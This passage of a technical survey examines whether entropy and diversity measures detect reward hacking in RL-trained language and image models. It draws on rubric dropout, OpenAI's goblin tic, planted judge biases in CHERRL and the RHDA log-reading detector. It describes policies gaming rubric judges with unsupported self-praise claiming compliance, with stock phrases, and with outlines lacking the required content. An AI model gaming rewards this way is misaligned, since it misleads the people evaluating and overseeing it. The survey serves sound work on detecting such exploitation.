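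On medical prompts, Yang and colleagues tried five dropout rates and a method that gives more weight to criteria on which answers differ. Late gold scores for these runs ranged from 27.0% to 30.1%. If entropy tracks exploitation, it should vary roughly with these scores, but the published entropy figures cover only the full-rubric run and the two dropout variants.

Dropout could also raise entropy without reducing exploitation. In the formula from Cui and colleagues, entropy falls faster when the answers that the policy already favors receive higher rewards. Randomly changing the rubric weakens this link between preference and reward, whether or not the missing criteria were exploitable. In the science data, independently dropping half the criteria removed about 20% of the variation in reward between answers, so the reduced and full rewards had a correlation of 0.89. If the added noise is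 unrelated to the policy's preferences, entropy should at first fall about 11% more slowly with independent dropout and 16% more slowly with block dropout, which removed about 30% of the variation. This rough calculation predicts the observed order of the three entropies without assuming anything about exploitation.

A slower run can look healthier only because its policy has changed less. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026), a paper on reusing training data, therefore recommends comparing entropy between runs at equal training scores instead of equal step counts. Late training rewards in the science runs were similar, at 94.8% with the full rubric and 95.7% with independent dropout, so the dropout run was not obviously behind. Its advantage in gold score also lasted through two full passes over the data. But rewards near their maximum are a poor measure of how much a policy has changed, and nobody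 has compared the entropy of these runs at equal training scores.

A useful control would keep the full rubric and add as much random noise to the reward as dropout does. If entropy rose and the gold score still fell, the higher entropy under dropout would be little evidence about exploitation.

### Entropy over a whole run

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) plot entropy throughout training in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write short stories against a fixed rubric. The training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the trained model's win rate against the starting model, as judged by GPT-5.2, leveled off within a few hundred steps. Entropy fell steadily to 73% of its initial value. The stories repeated more phrases, and a few contained stray foreign words or characters. When Motwani and colleagues instead introduced the criteria gradually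 and had the judge compare stories in pairs, entropy ended at 93% of its initial value and the win rate rose from 57.5% to 73.9%.

This again links lower entropy to worse results, but entropy declines so steadily that there is no obvious point at which to raise an alarm. Results from an intermediate version of the method, which used pairwise comparisons with all the criteria present from the start, also weaken the link. Entropy fell to 83% of its initial value within 300 steps, yet the policy still won 69.6% of its comparisons and scored slightly higher than the full method on another writing benchmark. Motwani and colleagues also tried randomly dropping criteria. The win rate rose from 57.5% to 65.7% on one benchmark and fell from 61.1% to 55.4% on another.

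In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the low entropy appeared before rubric training. They prepared models for that training in two ways. Some models imitated complete answers from a larger teacher model. Others wrote their own answers and learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities. A 3-billion-parameter model scored similarly on HealthBench either way, but imitation left it with much lower entropy. The researchers caution that higher entropy alone is not evidence of a better model.

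In later training on science rubrics, the policy first trained by imitation learned to add praise for its own compliance to its answers. One answer included the claim that it was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. By step 600, a search for such phrases flagged 75% of this policy's answers, compared with 2% of the other's. Instructing the judge to ignore unsupported claims lowered this policy's score from 0.83 to 0.40 but barely changed the other's.

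Low entropy came before the exploitation, as a warning sign would have to, but the two were observed on different datasets. The teacher had also been shown the rubrics and told to maximize the score, so its answers may have taught the policy to make these claims. Low entropy may therefore have been a by-product of imitating answers that already contained the beginnings of the exploit. In a separate run without that instruction, the policy exploited the judge with outlines that lacked the required content.

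### A stopping signal with a target

Entropy is cheap because it needs only the policy's own probabilities. Mahmoud and colleagues built a different signal from the same ingredient. They put the rubric in the prompt, sampled answers from the policy, and measured how likely those answers were with and without the rubric:

Δ = average per token of [log π(answer given prompt) − log π(answer given prompt and rubric)]

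The self-internalization gap, Δ, is the average log-probability without the rubric minus the average log-probability with it. If these are −0.9 and −0.6, Δ is −0.3. As the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without the rubric in its prompt, Δ rises toward zero.

In each of the four main runs, Δ correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 or higher, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weaker judge, both peaked midway through training while the training reward kept rising. In medical runs with that judge, the two peaks came at the same checkpoint for policies with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Δ peaked 75 steps earlier for one with 32 billion. A developer can recognize a peak only after the values stop rising, so Δ is better suited to choosing a checkpoint than to preventing a decline.

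Unlike entropy, Δ compares the policy with a description of the desired behavior, so a loss of diversity doesn't necessarily make Δ worse. Its weakness is that it relies on the rubric being correct. With the better judge, Δ kept improving until near the end of medical training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

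## One repeated feature: OpenAI's goblins and planted judge biases

The rubric-trained policies repeated so many headers that this may have lowered their average entropy. A policy can also exploit a reward through a single word or a closing sentence while the rest of its text stays as varied as before. OpenAI traced one such habit, frequent mentions of goblins, to a reward for playful style. In a separate experiment, researchers planted known biases in a judge and recorded when the policy began to exploit them.

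### How the goblins spread

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company began checking for verbal tics after users complained in November 2025 that the new model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to add the word to the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but neither increase looked alarming at the time.

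Goblin mentions rose more with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI could see where they were concentrated. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" one came with an instruction to be playful and undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so on average a Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as a response from the other settings.

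To find the cause, OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This resembles the paired test that a developer could have run on "postponees" or the weddings, but it is less conclusive because a reply that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward may have favored playfulness in general. OpenAI also published no human ratings of the same outputs.

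The reward applied only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but during training creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instruction. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which outputs with creature mentions enter later supervised fine-tuning data, making the next model more likely to produce them. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

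The change in goblin mentions depended on the personality setting. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* takes its figures for the change between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI's chart. Mentions rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky and 265% under Friendly, and fell under Efficient and Professional. A developer who tested only Efficient or Professional would have concluded that the problem was going away.

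OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, not to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creature unless it is clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reprints the instruction.

Nobody has published the gold measure needed to tell whether this counts as exploitation. The reward for playfulness scored creature words too highly if users of the Nerdy personality did not want so many of them, though OpenAI calls a single goblin harmless or even charming. Outside that personality, the known reward did not apply, so the goblins there were a side effect of training for which the policy received no reward. The evidence that the goblins lowered quality is mainly complaints from users and employees.

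### What a rare word does to entropy

OpenAI contrasts the goblins with faults that show up as a failing evaluation or a spiking training metric. It does not list the metrics it tracked, so we can't tell whether policy entropy or distinct-n was among them. A rough calculation suggests that neither would have helped detect the goblins.

OpenAI has not published how often its models write "goblin". Suppose, hypothetically, that the word starts at 1 in a million words and becomes 2.75 times as common, which matches the 175% increase. Suppose also that the distribution of all the other words has an entropy of 7 nats and that those words keep their relative proportions. If p is the frequency of "goblin", the entropy of the whole word distribution is

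H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + 7(1 − p)

| Hypothetical starting frequency | Increase | Change in entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2.75-fold | +0.00001 |
| 1 in a million | 40-fold, as under Nerdy | +0.00016 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.75-fold | +0.00028 |

The changes in entropy are tiny increases, as in the earlier example of an overrated rare answer. With these numbers, entropy would keep rising until "goblin" made up about 1 word in 1,100, or one every few pages. These changes would not trigger a monitor set to detect falling entropy.

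Policy entropy depends on the context of each token, so it could fall where the model chooses a metaphor. Suppose one answer in a hundred contains a metaphor, and the model now nearly always picks a goblin where it once chose among many candidates. If this lowers the entropy at that token by 4 nats, and answers average 300 tokens, average policy entropy falls by 4/30,000, or about 0.00013 nats. The full-rubric and independent-dropout runs in *Rubric Dropout* differed by about 400 times as much, and their entropy was noisy from step to step.

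Counting the word directly works much better, given enough text. If "goblin" initially made up 1 in a million words, a million answers of 300 words each would contain it about 300 times before the increase and 825 times after. A count of 300 typically varies by only about 17 by chance. But in a sample the size of the one Kirk and colleagues used, with 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, the expected count would rise from 2.4 to 6.6, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

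An outside attempt to find the goblins ran into this problem. Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, had posted a plot of creature words in GPT models' answers over time as evidence that the habit was real. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post, then tested five GPT models with a few short prompts, running each prompt ten times per model. When asked what they would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure, the models mentioned goblins in 2 of 50 answers, both from older models. The post treated this as evidence against RLHF as the cause, but OpenAI's account later contradicted that conclusion. If one answer in a thousand contains a goblin, a tester needs about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

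Another prompt asked for a creature whose name is one word beginning with G, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each answered "giraffe" all ten times. A measure of diversity within a prompt would have flagged these answers, even though they were harmless and contained no goblins.

A raw count needs something to compare it with. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, recommend two measures for any suspected pattern:

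incidence = responses containing the pattern / all eligible responses

unwarranted incidence = responses in which a reader finds the pattern unnecessary or inappropriate / all eligible responses

The distinction matters for creature words, since OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Wu and colleagues also advise comparing texts with the same purpose and adjusting for length, because any pattern has more chances to appear in a longer answer. They describe preference training as a plausible but unsettled cause of the overused words in scientific abstracts.

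### A judge with a known flaw

The goblins have a known reward but no gold measure. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, arranged to have both by adding a bias to a judge on purpose. Their system is called CHERRL, short for Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL. One judge scores each answer against a rubric, which gives a clean reward. A second judge checks the answer for one planted feature. The policy trains on the sum:

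proxy reward = clean reward + α × b

Here b is 1 if the second judge finds the feature and 0 otherwise, and α was 0.5 in the main experiments. The clean reward is the gold measure. It comes from a language model and may have faults, but in a small check it differed from human scores by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct (instruction following) and HealthBench (medical questions). In separate runs on each dataset, they planted one of four biases in the judge, which gave a bonus for particular words, a warm closing, a fixed layout or self-praise. In the VerInstruct runs, the rewarded words were variants of "empower" and the layout had three parts. In the HealthBench run that rewarded particular words, the policy learned to end its answers with an invitation to "feel free" to ask more.

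They define the onset of exploitation by two conditions, both applied to averages over five steps:

- The average gap between the proxy and clean rewards reaches a threshold of 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12. Because the bonus is worth 0.5, these thresholds mean that the second judge finds the feature in 16%, 20% or 24% of outputs.
- Among outputs with a proxy reward of at least 0.99, the share that contain the feature reaches 15%, 20%, 25% or 30%. A text-matching rule decides which outputs contain it.

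Each of the 12 threshold pairs gives a candidate onset, the first step at which both conditions hold. The most common candidate becomes the official onset, and the earliest and latest candidates give a range.

Both conditions count the planted feature, and neither requires the clean reward to stall or fall. The rule therefore identifies when the feature became common, which could be before the damage. The second condition also favors the feature by construction, because an answer that contains it needs a clean reward of only 0.49 to count as high-scoring, compared with 0.99 for an answer without it.

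### From step 68 to step 478

| Dataset | Planted feature | Onset (range) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed layout | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | Warm closing | none | | |
| HealthBench | Warm closing | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 43.2 |
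| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Fixed layout | none | | |

The exploits hurt benchmark performance to varying degrees. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the untrained model scored 31.7 and a model trained without a planted bias scored 33.3. All three policies that exploited a bias on VerInstruct scored below the untrained model. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 and the model trained without a bias scored 47.4. The policies that learned stock words and warm closings lost most of that gain but scored no lower than the untrained model. Only the self-praising policy scored clearly below it.

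The odds ratio helps explain the timing. It compares the odds of finding the feature in successful and unsuccessful answers over the first 60 steps, so a ratio above 1 means that successful answers contained the feature more often. On each dataset, a higher ratio went with an earlier onset. Wang and colleagues suggest that training toward the rubric reinforces features already common in successful answers, so the policy finds the bonus sooner. If so, the earliest exploits are also the ones that look most like good behavior.

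Six runs are a small sample for a claim about timing. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that the onset of reward hacking in coding tasks varied substantially even between repeated runs. The 23-step gap between the first two HealthBench onsets could easily be chance, though a gap of almost 400 steps is less likely to be. The size of the bonus also affects timing. In the HealthBench run on wording, onset came at step 133 with α = 0.3 and at step 70 with α = 1.

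Once discovered, the shortcuts spread at very different speeds. In that same HealthBench setting with α = 0.5, prevalence of the phrase rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. The VerInstruct layout took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. The layout was harder to produce. When told to use it, the untrained model succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A team that tested its policy every 20 steps might get only one reading during the HealthBench rise.

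In two runs, the policy did not exploit the reward, and the proxy and clean rewards stayed close together. Wang and colleagues suspect that warm closings are so rare in instruction-following answers, and rigid layouts so rare in medical ones, that the policy rarely received the bonus. They think longer training might have changed this.

### Diversity in the same runs

Those two runs would make good controls for testing a diversity alarm because they used the same model, algorithm and bonus size as the six exploiting runs. But Wang and colleagues report no policy entropy or other diversity measure for any of the runs in the paper or its appendices. They have released their code, so another team could rerun the experiments and record these measures.

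Suppose answers are 300 words long and the stock closing is 10 words. When 20% of answers contain the closing, two randomly chosen answers both contain it only 4% of the time, so the average word overlap rises by 4% of 10/300, or about 0.1 percentage points. Even when every answer contains it, the overlap rises by only about 3 points. Measures that compare pairs react late because both answers must contain the phrase. A direct count would already have gone from near zero to 20% when the overlap had risen by only about 0.1 points.

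This estimate assumes that the rest of the text stays as varied as before. If training against the biased judge also narrowed the answers in other ways, average diversity could fall noticeably. Checking this would require a rerun.

### An agent that reads training logs

Developers of a real system don't know which phrase to count. Wang and colleagues built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA) to find it. RHDA is a language model with tools for reading and analyzing training logs. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, outputs and proxy scores from each step, but not to the clean reward or the planted bias.

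In successful cases, the agent sampled outputs from the whole run and looked for a feature that late answers shared and early ones lacked. It then measured how common that feature was at several checkpoints, found where the frequency began to rise, and examined the steps around that point. In one HealthBench trace, it found the "feel free" closings this way and dated the onset to step 91, the same as the official onset. An earlier version that used a different model compared only the first and last checkpoints of a VerInstruct run, and it identified the exploit but dated it to step 631 instead of step 116.

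The comparison covered the six exploiting runs. Some of the competing methods used Claude Code, a general coding agent, with various underlying models. Two simpler monitors read three of the policy's answers, along with its reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

| Detector | Total error (steps) | Total distance outside the ranges (steps) | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
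| RHDA, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 |
| Simple monitor | 217, over three runs | 172, over three runs | 3 |
| Simple monitor with scores | 300, over three runs | 255, over three runs | 3 |

Both simple monitors missed all three exploits on HealthBench, and showing one of them the proxy scores did not help. An answer that ends by inviting further questions looks normal unless the reader knows that earlier answers ended differently.

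The evidence that RHDA beats a general coding agent is weaker. RHDA and a general agent using the same model, Qwen3.5-plus, differed only in their tools and procedure. RHDA's total error was 78 steps lower, but that advantage came from the VerInstruct run with particular words, where its error was 88 steps lower. On the other five runs combined, the general agent was slightly more accurate, with a total error of 94 steps against RHDA's 104.

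RHDA also sometimes gave the wrong diagnosis even when its date was correct. In the run that rewarded warm closings, it diagnosed commentary padding with one model and growing verbosity with the other. A developer who acted on those labels would have penalized the wrong behavior.

The larger gap in the evaluation is that Wang and colleagues don't report the detectors' results for the two runs without exploitation, or for training without a planted bias. We therefore don't know how often RHDA would raise a false alarm. RHDA also analyzed completed logs, in which the late outputs made the exploit obvious. It can show a developer which checkpoint to go back to, for about five cents per run, but nobody has tested whether it would have detected the exploit at step 91 without the later outputs.

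### Searching for a feature nobody has named

Another way to search is to count thousands of features automatically. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* for a Qwen3 model that learned to play the negotiation game Diplomacy. They ran the game logs through a separate language model and used a sparse autoencoder to break that model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognizable kind of text. They then looked for features that became more or less common during the Qwen3 model's training.

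One feature tracked duplicate messages. The reward included 0.02 points for each message sent during certain phases, so repeating a message was an easy way to earn more. The policy also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A simple text search confirmed that both kinds of duplicate had increased. As with the goblins, a habit that training had rewarded in one setting spread to a similar one.

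Automatic searches produce many false leads. The autoencoder had about 262,000 features. If each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of appearing to change when it had not, about 262 would appear to change by luck. For this reason, Wu and colleagues recommend finding patterns in one sample and testing them in another. Even a real change can be hard to use. Yan and colleagues asked volunteers to tell early excerpts from late ones. Knowing what to look for improved accuracy for 7 of 12 groups of features, but for only 1 of 6 descriptions that a language model had written from summaries of the games.

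The search also depends on the exploit taking a recurring form. All the biases in CHERRL reward something visible in the text. The medical policies in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* instead benefited from a judge's leniency, so their outputs need not share a phrase or layout that the search could find.

A feature that becomes common among high-scoring outputs may reflect a skill rather than an exploit. Yan and colleagues compared their successful Diplomacy run with one that stopped improving. A single feature separated the two runs at step 6, three steps before their rewards diverged. It tracked correct use of the command that ends a phase of the game, and the successful policy used that command more and more. A detector that flagged every fast-rising feature would have flagged the better run, so a developer still needs a gold measure to tell a skill from an exploit.

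## Image generators that converge on one high-scoring style

An agent had to search training logs to find the "feel free" closings, but anyone can see when an image generator has converged on one style by comparing a few pictures. The same pose, palette or texture appears whatever the prompt asked for. Several image scoring models are also public, so researchers can train against one and check the results with the others.

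### Training a model that removes noise

A diffusion model starts from random noise and, guided by the prompt, removes some of it at each of several dozen steps until a picture remains. A random seed determines the starting noise, so different seeds normally give different pictures. Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX are flow models, which are closely related and also turn noise into a picture step by step.

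The reward is usually another network's score for the finished picture. The LAION aesthetic predictor rates beauty from 1 to 10 without using the prompt. PickScore and HPSv2 were trained on people's choices between pictures and also take the prompt into account.

Flow-GRPO adapts GRPO to flow models by raising the probability of the denoising steps that produced pictures scoring above their group's average. When the scorer is a neural network, the developer can use a more direct method, calculating how the score would change with each pixel and tracing that effect back through the denoising steps to the model's weights.

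### The animal pictures

In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), Clark, Vicol and colleagues used the direct method on Stable Diffusion 1.4. In one experiment, they trained it to score higher on the LAION aesthetic predictor, using 45 prompts that each named a common animal. The images improved at first, but eventually the model produced very similar high-scoring images. The paper shows this with sample images and gives no diversity figures.

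The LAION predictor doesn't take the prompt as input, so nothing in the reward favors different scenes for different animals. The sentiment reward behind the wedding stories had the same gap. With the same prompts, training on HPSv2 gave more colorful and less photorealistic pictures than training on the other scorers, so the reward helps determine which style a model converges on. That would also be true of a reward without faults.

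A second scorer gives some idea of how much of a gain is specific to one reward. The starting model scored 0.270 on HPSv2. Training on HPSv2 raised this to 0.354, while training on PickScore raised it to only 0.287, about a fifth of that gain. Both scorers are versions of the same vision-language network fine-tuned on human preferences, so the check is not fully independent.

Clark and colleagues called the collapse reward hacking and took it as a sign of deficiencies in the reward. To prevent it, they tried randomly disabling parts of the LAION predictor during training, but the pictures still converged even when they disabled 95% of it. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) explain that the average of many randomly damaged scorers is another scorer, and maximizing its expected score still favors a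 few pictures. Rubric Dropout's reduced rubrics also average out to a fixed reward, so by the same reasoning, any lasting benefit has to come from its effect on the course of training.

Jena and colleagues conclude that maximizing expected reward unavoidably leads to reward hacking. But they use the term for a model that produces only a very small set of samples, so their proof concerns lost diversity and doesn't show that the pictures get worse. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) also attribute the loss of diversity to the training objective, along with imperfect rewards. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which even a correct reward narrowed the policy. We would need other scores from the same checkpoints to tell whether the model that made the animal pictures was exploiting the LAION predictor.

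### Diversity fell first, and quality later

He, Ye and colleagues (2025) report such scores for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in *GARDO*. The reward in their main experiments was GenEval, in which an object detector checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right number, colors and positions. They evaluated the models on 200 other prompts with five scorers that were not used as rewards. Aesthetic rates beauty, CLIPScore measures how well the picture matches the prompt, and PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv3 predict human preference. To measure diversity, they generated four pictures per prompt, turned each into a vector with the vision network DINOv3, and averaged the cosine distance between pairs.

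The table shows results for DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement learning method that works differently from GRPO. Diversity is multiplied by 100.

| Checkpoint | GenEval (reward) | Aesthetic | PickScore | ImageReward | CLIPScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.63 | 5.07 | 22.40 | 0.83 | 28.2 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| KL penalty, step 400 | 0.72 | 4.87 | 22.54 | 1.14 | 29.1 | 11.51 | 13.87 |
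| KL penalty, step 1,200 | 0.90 | 4.55 | 21.96 | 0.89 | 29.0 | 10.04 | 13.70 |
| No penalty, step 400 | 0.94 | 4.23 | 21.85 | 0.62 | 28.8 | 5.66 | 11.78 |
| GARDO, step 400 | 0.95 | 5.23 | 22.59 | 1.10 | 29.2 | 12.17 | 14.57 |

With the KL penalty, diversity had dropped by 36% at step 400, while four of the five held-out quality scores had risen. Over the next 800 steps, the reward kept rising and all five quality scores fell, but diversity barely changed. About 98% of the total loss of diversity had happened by step 400, when most of the quality scores were at their best recorded values.

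An alarm set at a 30% drop in diversity would have gone off by step 400, in time to prevent most of that decline. But it would also have gone off for the GARDO policy, which had lost 33% of its diversity and beat the starting model on every held-out score. With only two checkpoints after the start, we can't tell whether diversity fell faster in one run than in the other before step 400.

Diversity looks more useful as a signal when the runs being compared have reached the same reward. At a GenEval score of about 0.95, the policy trained without a penalty had a diversity of 11.78 and an HPSv3 score of 5.66, compared with 14.57 and 12.17 for GARDO. GARDO's bonus for varied pictures could explain the difference in diversity, but He and colleagues also used GRPO to train a version without the bonus. At 2,000 steps and a GenEval score of 0.95, that version had a diversity of 19.98 and an HPSv3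 score of 8.61. Ordinary GRPO with the same GenEval score had 15.6 and 6.73, and its pictures had blurred backgrounds and visible artifacts. In both comparisons, the policy that exploited the reward more also produced less varied pictures. The study reports no repeated runs, so we don't know how much of the difference is due to chance.

### Less variety with better pictures

In *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX on PickScore and generated 100 pictures for each of 85 prompts. The average distance between pictures for the same prompt, measured with an earlier DINO network, dropped from 0.70 to 0.54. The Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a set contains, dropped from 5.1 to 2.8. All five scores not used in training went up. If those scores are right, the loss of diversity was a false alarm about reward exploitation, though scorers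 that learned from similar human choices could all overrate the same glossy style.

Accuracy can also rise as variety falls. In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) examined a Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium model trained on GenEval using Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty. On new prompts, the share of correct pictures rose from 51% to 91%, while the average distance between pictures for the same prompt fell from 0.36 to 0.24. Part of this fall came from the model making fewer mistakes, since incorrect pictures vary more than correct ones.

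Diversity fell most, from 0.39 to 0.22, on prompts about position, such as "a cup left of an umbrella". The model also gained its clearest new ability on these prompts, with accuracy rising from 16% to 94%. The starting model had failed all 32 attempts at each of 31 of the 100 position prompts. The trained model got those 31 right 93% of the time, using one stereotyped layout.

A version trained without the KL penalty scored about the same overall, at 92%, but gave every picture the same pale background, and different seeds produced nearly identical compositions. The detector checks only the objects, so a background that makes them easy to recognize can spread to every prompt. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) similarly suggests that PickScore dipped late in GenEval training because the detector favors simple, unambiguous pictures. The template of OpenAI's summarizer spread across unrelated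 posts in much the same way.

The detector did register some of the harm on individual prompts, although the overall score hid it. The model trained without the penalty lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy on ten prompts, compared with one prompt for the model trained with it. For "a white sandwich", 28% of the starting model's pictures were correct, compared with 84% for the model trained with the penalty and 3% for the model trained without it.

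The diversity measurements also don't capture the pale background. He and colleagues, Tan and colleagues, and Zhang and Liu report distances between pictures for the same prompt. These distances reflect the nearly identical compositions, but detecting a palette shared by all prompts would require comparing pictures across prompts.

### Restoring variety without restoring quality

GARDO has separate parts for exploitation and loss of diversity, although a fix for one should usually fix the other if exploitation caused the loss. The first part applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of pictures whose reward looks suspiciously high compared with their Aesthetic and ImageReward scores. The second multiplies the training signal of an above-average picture by its distance from the nearest other picture in its group.

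| GRPO on GenEval, step 2,000 | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| KL penalty on all pictures | 0.81 | 22.5 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity part | 0.95 | 22.1 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| Full GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The table leaves out Aesthetic and ImageReward because GARDO uses them to decide which pictures to penalize, so they are not fully held out. The selective penalty recovered 63% of the lost HPSv3 score and 70% of the lost diversity, although it does not reward variety. We would expect this if exploitation had caused much of the narrowing, but also if any KL penalty keeps pictures varied by holding the policy near its starting point. Penalizing a random tenth of the pictures would help separate the two explanations.

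Adding the diversity bonus raised diversity above its starting value, while PickScore and HPSv3 improved but stayed slightly below their starting values. Tracking only diversity would have suggested a full recovery. This would have been especially misleading here because the bonus and the diversity measurement both use DINOv3.

Tan and colleagues tested fixes that separate the two effects more clearly. Their Perc-EC method rewards variation in the features that the PickScore network extracts from pictures. Perc-VC instead ties that variation to variation in the compressed form FLUX uses to build an image.

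| FLUX trained on PickScore | Aesthetic | ImageReward | HPSv2.1 | Unified Reward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.84 | 1.09 | 0.312 | 3.54 | 0.70 |
| No diversity measure | 6.31 | 1.38 | 0.337 | 3.74 | 0.54 |
| KL penalty | 6.00 | 1.29 | 0.323 | 3.58 | 0.61 |
| Perc-VC, weak setting | 6.39 | 1.49 | 0.348 | 3.82 | 0.61 |
| Perc-EC, strong setting | 6.24 | 1.34 | 0.334 | 3.67 | 0.78 |

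The KL penalty and the weak Perc-VC setting gave the same diversity, but Perc-VC scored better on all four held-out measures. Strong Perc-EC made the model's output more varied than before training, but its held-out scores were slightly lower than those of the ordinary run, which had the least varied output in the table. Diversity is therefore a weak indicator of which of these policies makes the best pictures.

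Quality can also collapse while pictures stay fairly varied. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 for beauty with a limited number of queries to the scorer. They distinguish "semantic collapse", in which pictures lose their recognizable content, from "diversity collapse". PPO with a KL penalty had a diversity of 0.47 by LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference, close to the 0.49 of their own method, but its ImageReward score was −1.35, against 1.14 for theirs. The diversity gap was larger by another measure, DreamSim (0.44 against 0.53), so whether a diversity check would miss this collapse depends partly on the measure. The three PPO runs also differed widely from one another.

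Rewarding diversity directly gives the policy another score to exploit. Clark and colleagues added an LPIPS bonus to the aesthetic reward, which made pictures within a batch differ more but lowered their aesthetic score and could make them overly stylized. Liu and colleagues warn that noisy, low-quality pictures can get an exaggerated bonus because they are unlike everything else, so they cap the bonus. If a policy was trained to produce diverse pictures, high diversity is only weak evidence that it isn't exploiting its reward model.

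When a drop in diversity suggests reward exploitation, developers can stop training early, return to an earlier checkpoint, or finish training and then shrink the model's weight changes toward zero. Shrinking the changes worked better than choosing an earlier checkpoint when Clark and colleagues trained an image generator on HPSv2 and checked it with PickScore.

### How much carries over to text

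The image results say nothing about policy entropy as an alarm for language models. In a flow model trained this way, the network chooses the average outcome of each denoising step, and a preset schedule fixes the amount of noise around it. For a step with d dimensions and noise variance s², the entropy is

H = (d/2) log(2πe s²)

This formula does not depend on the network's weights, so training can make every seed produce the same picture while policy entropy stays constant. Tan and colleagues observed diversity falling while their entropy measure hardly changed. In a language model, by contrast, the network sets the probability of every token, so training can change policy entropy directly.

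The timing of the diversity loss may apply better to language models. Most of the entropy loss in the mathematics runs by Cui and colleagues also came early, while accuracy was rising. If the same happens in chat training, a developer who waits for a further drop in diversity could miss a later fall in quality like the one in the run with the KL penalty.

Sameness can be a bigger problem in images than in text. People who ask an image generator for a living room often want several options, so four nearly identical rooms are less useful, even if each is attractive. In text, a repeated template can be part of a correct answer. Someone who asks for a meeting summary may want the same headings as last week, and a program that reads a model's output may need exactly the same fields every time.

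Developers of language models can still copy the experimental design by scoring the same checkpoints with several reward models that weren't used in training. They would also need to remove the requested format before measuring diversity. Otherwise, a model that has learned to follow a house style will look as if it has collapsed.

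## Does low diversity predict later exploitation? Two experiments

The image studies measured diversity and quality at the same checkpoints. Low diversity can serve as a warning only if it appears before quality falls. Two papers from June 2026 provide evidence on this timing. One fits a statistical model to nearly 2,000 small steps in training. The other compares three policies and attributes the worst outcome to low initial entropy.

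### Sorting transitions by direction

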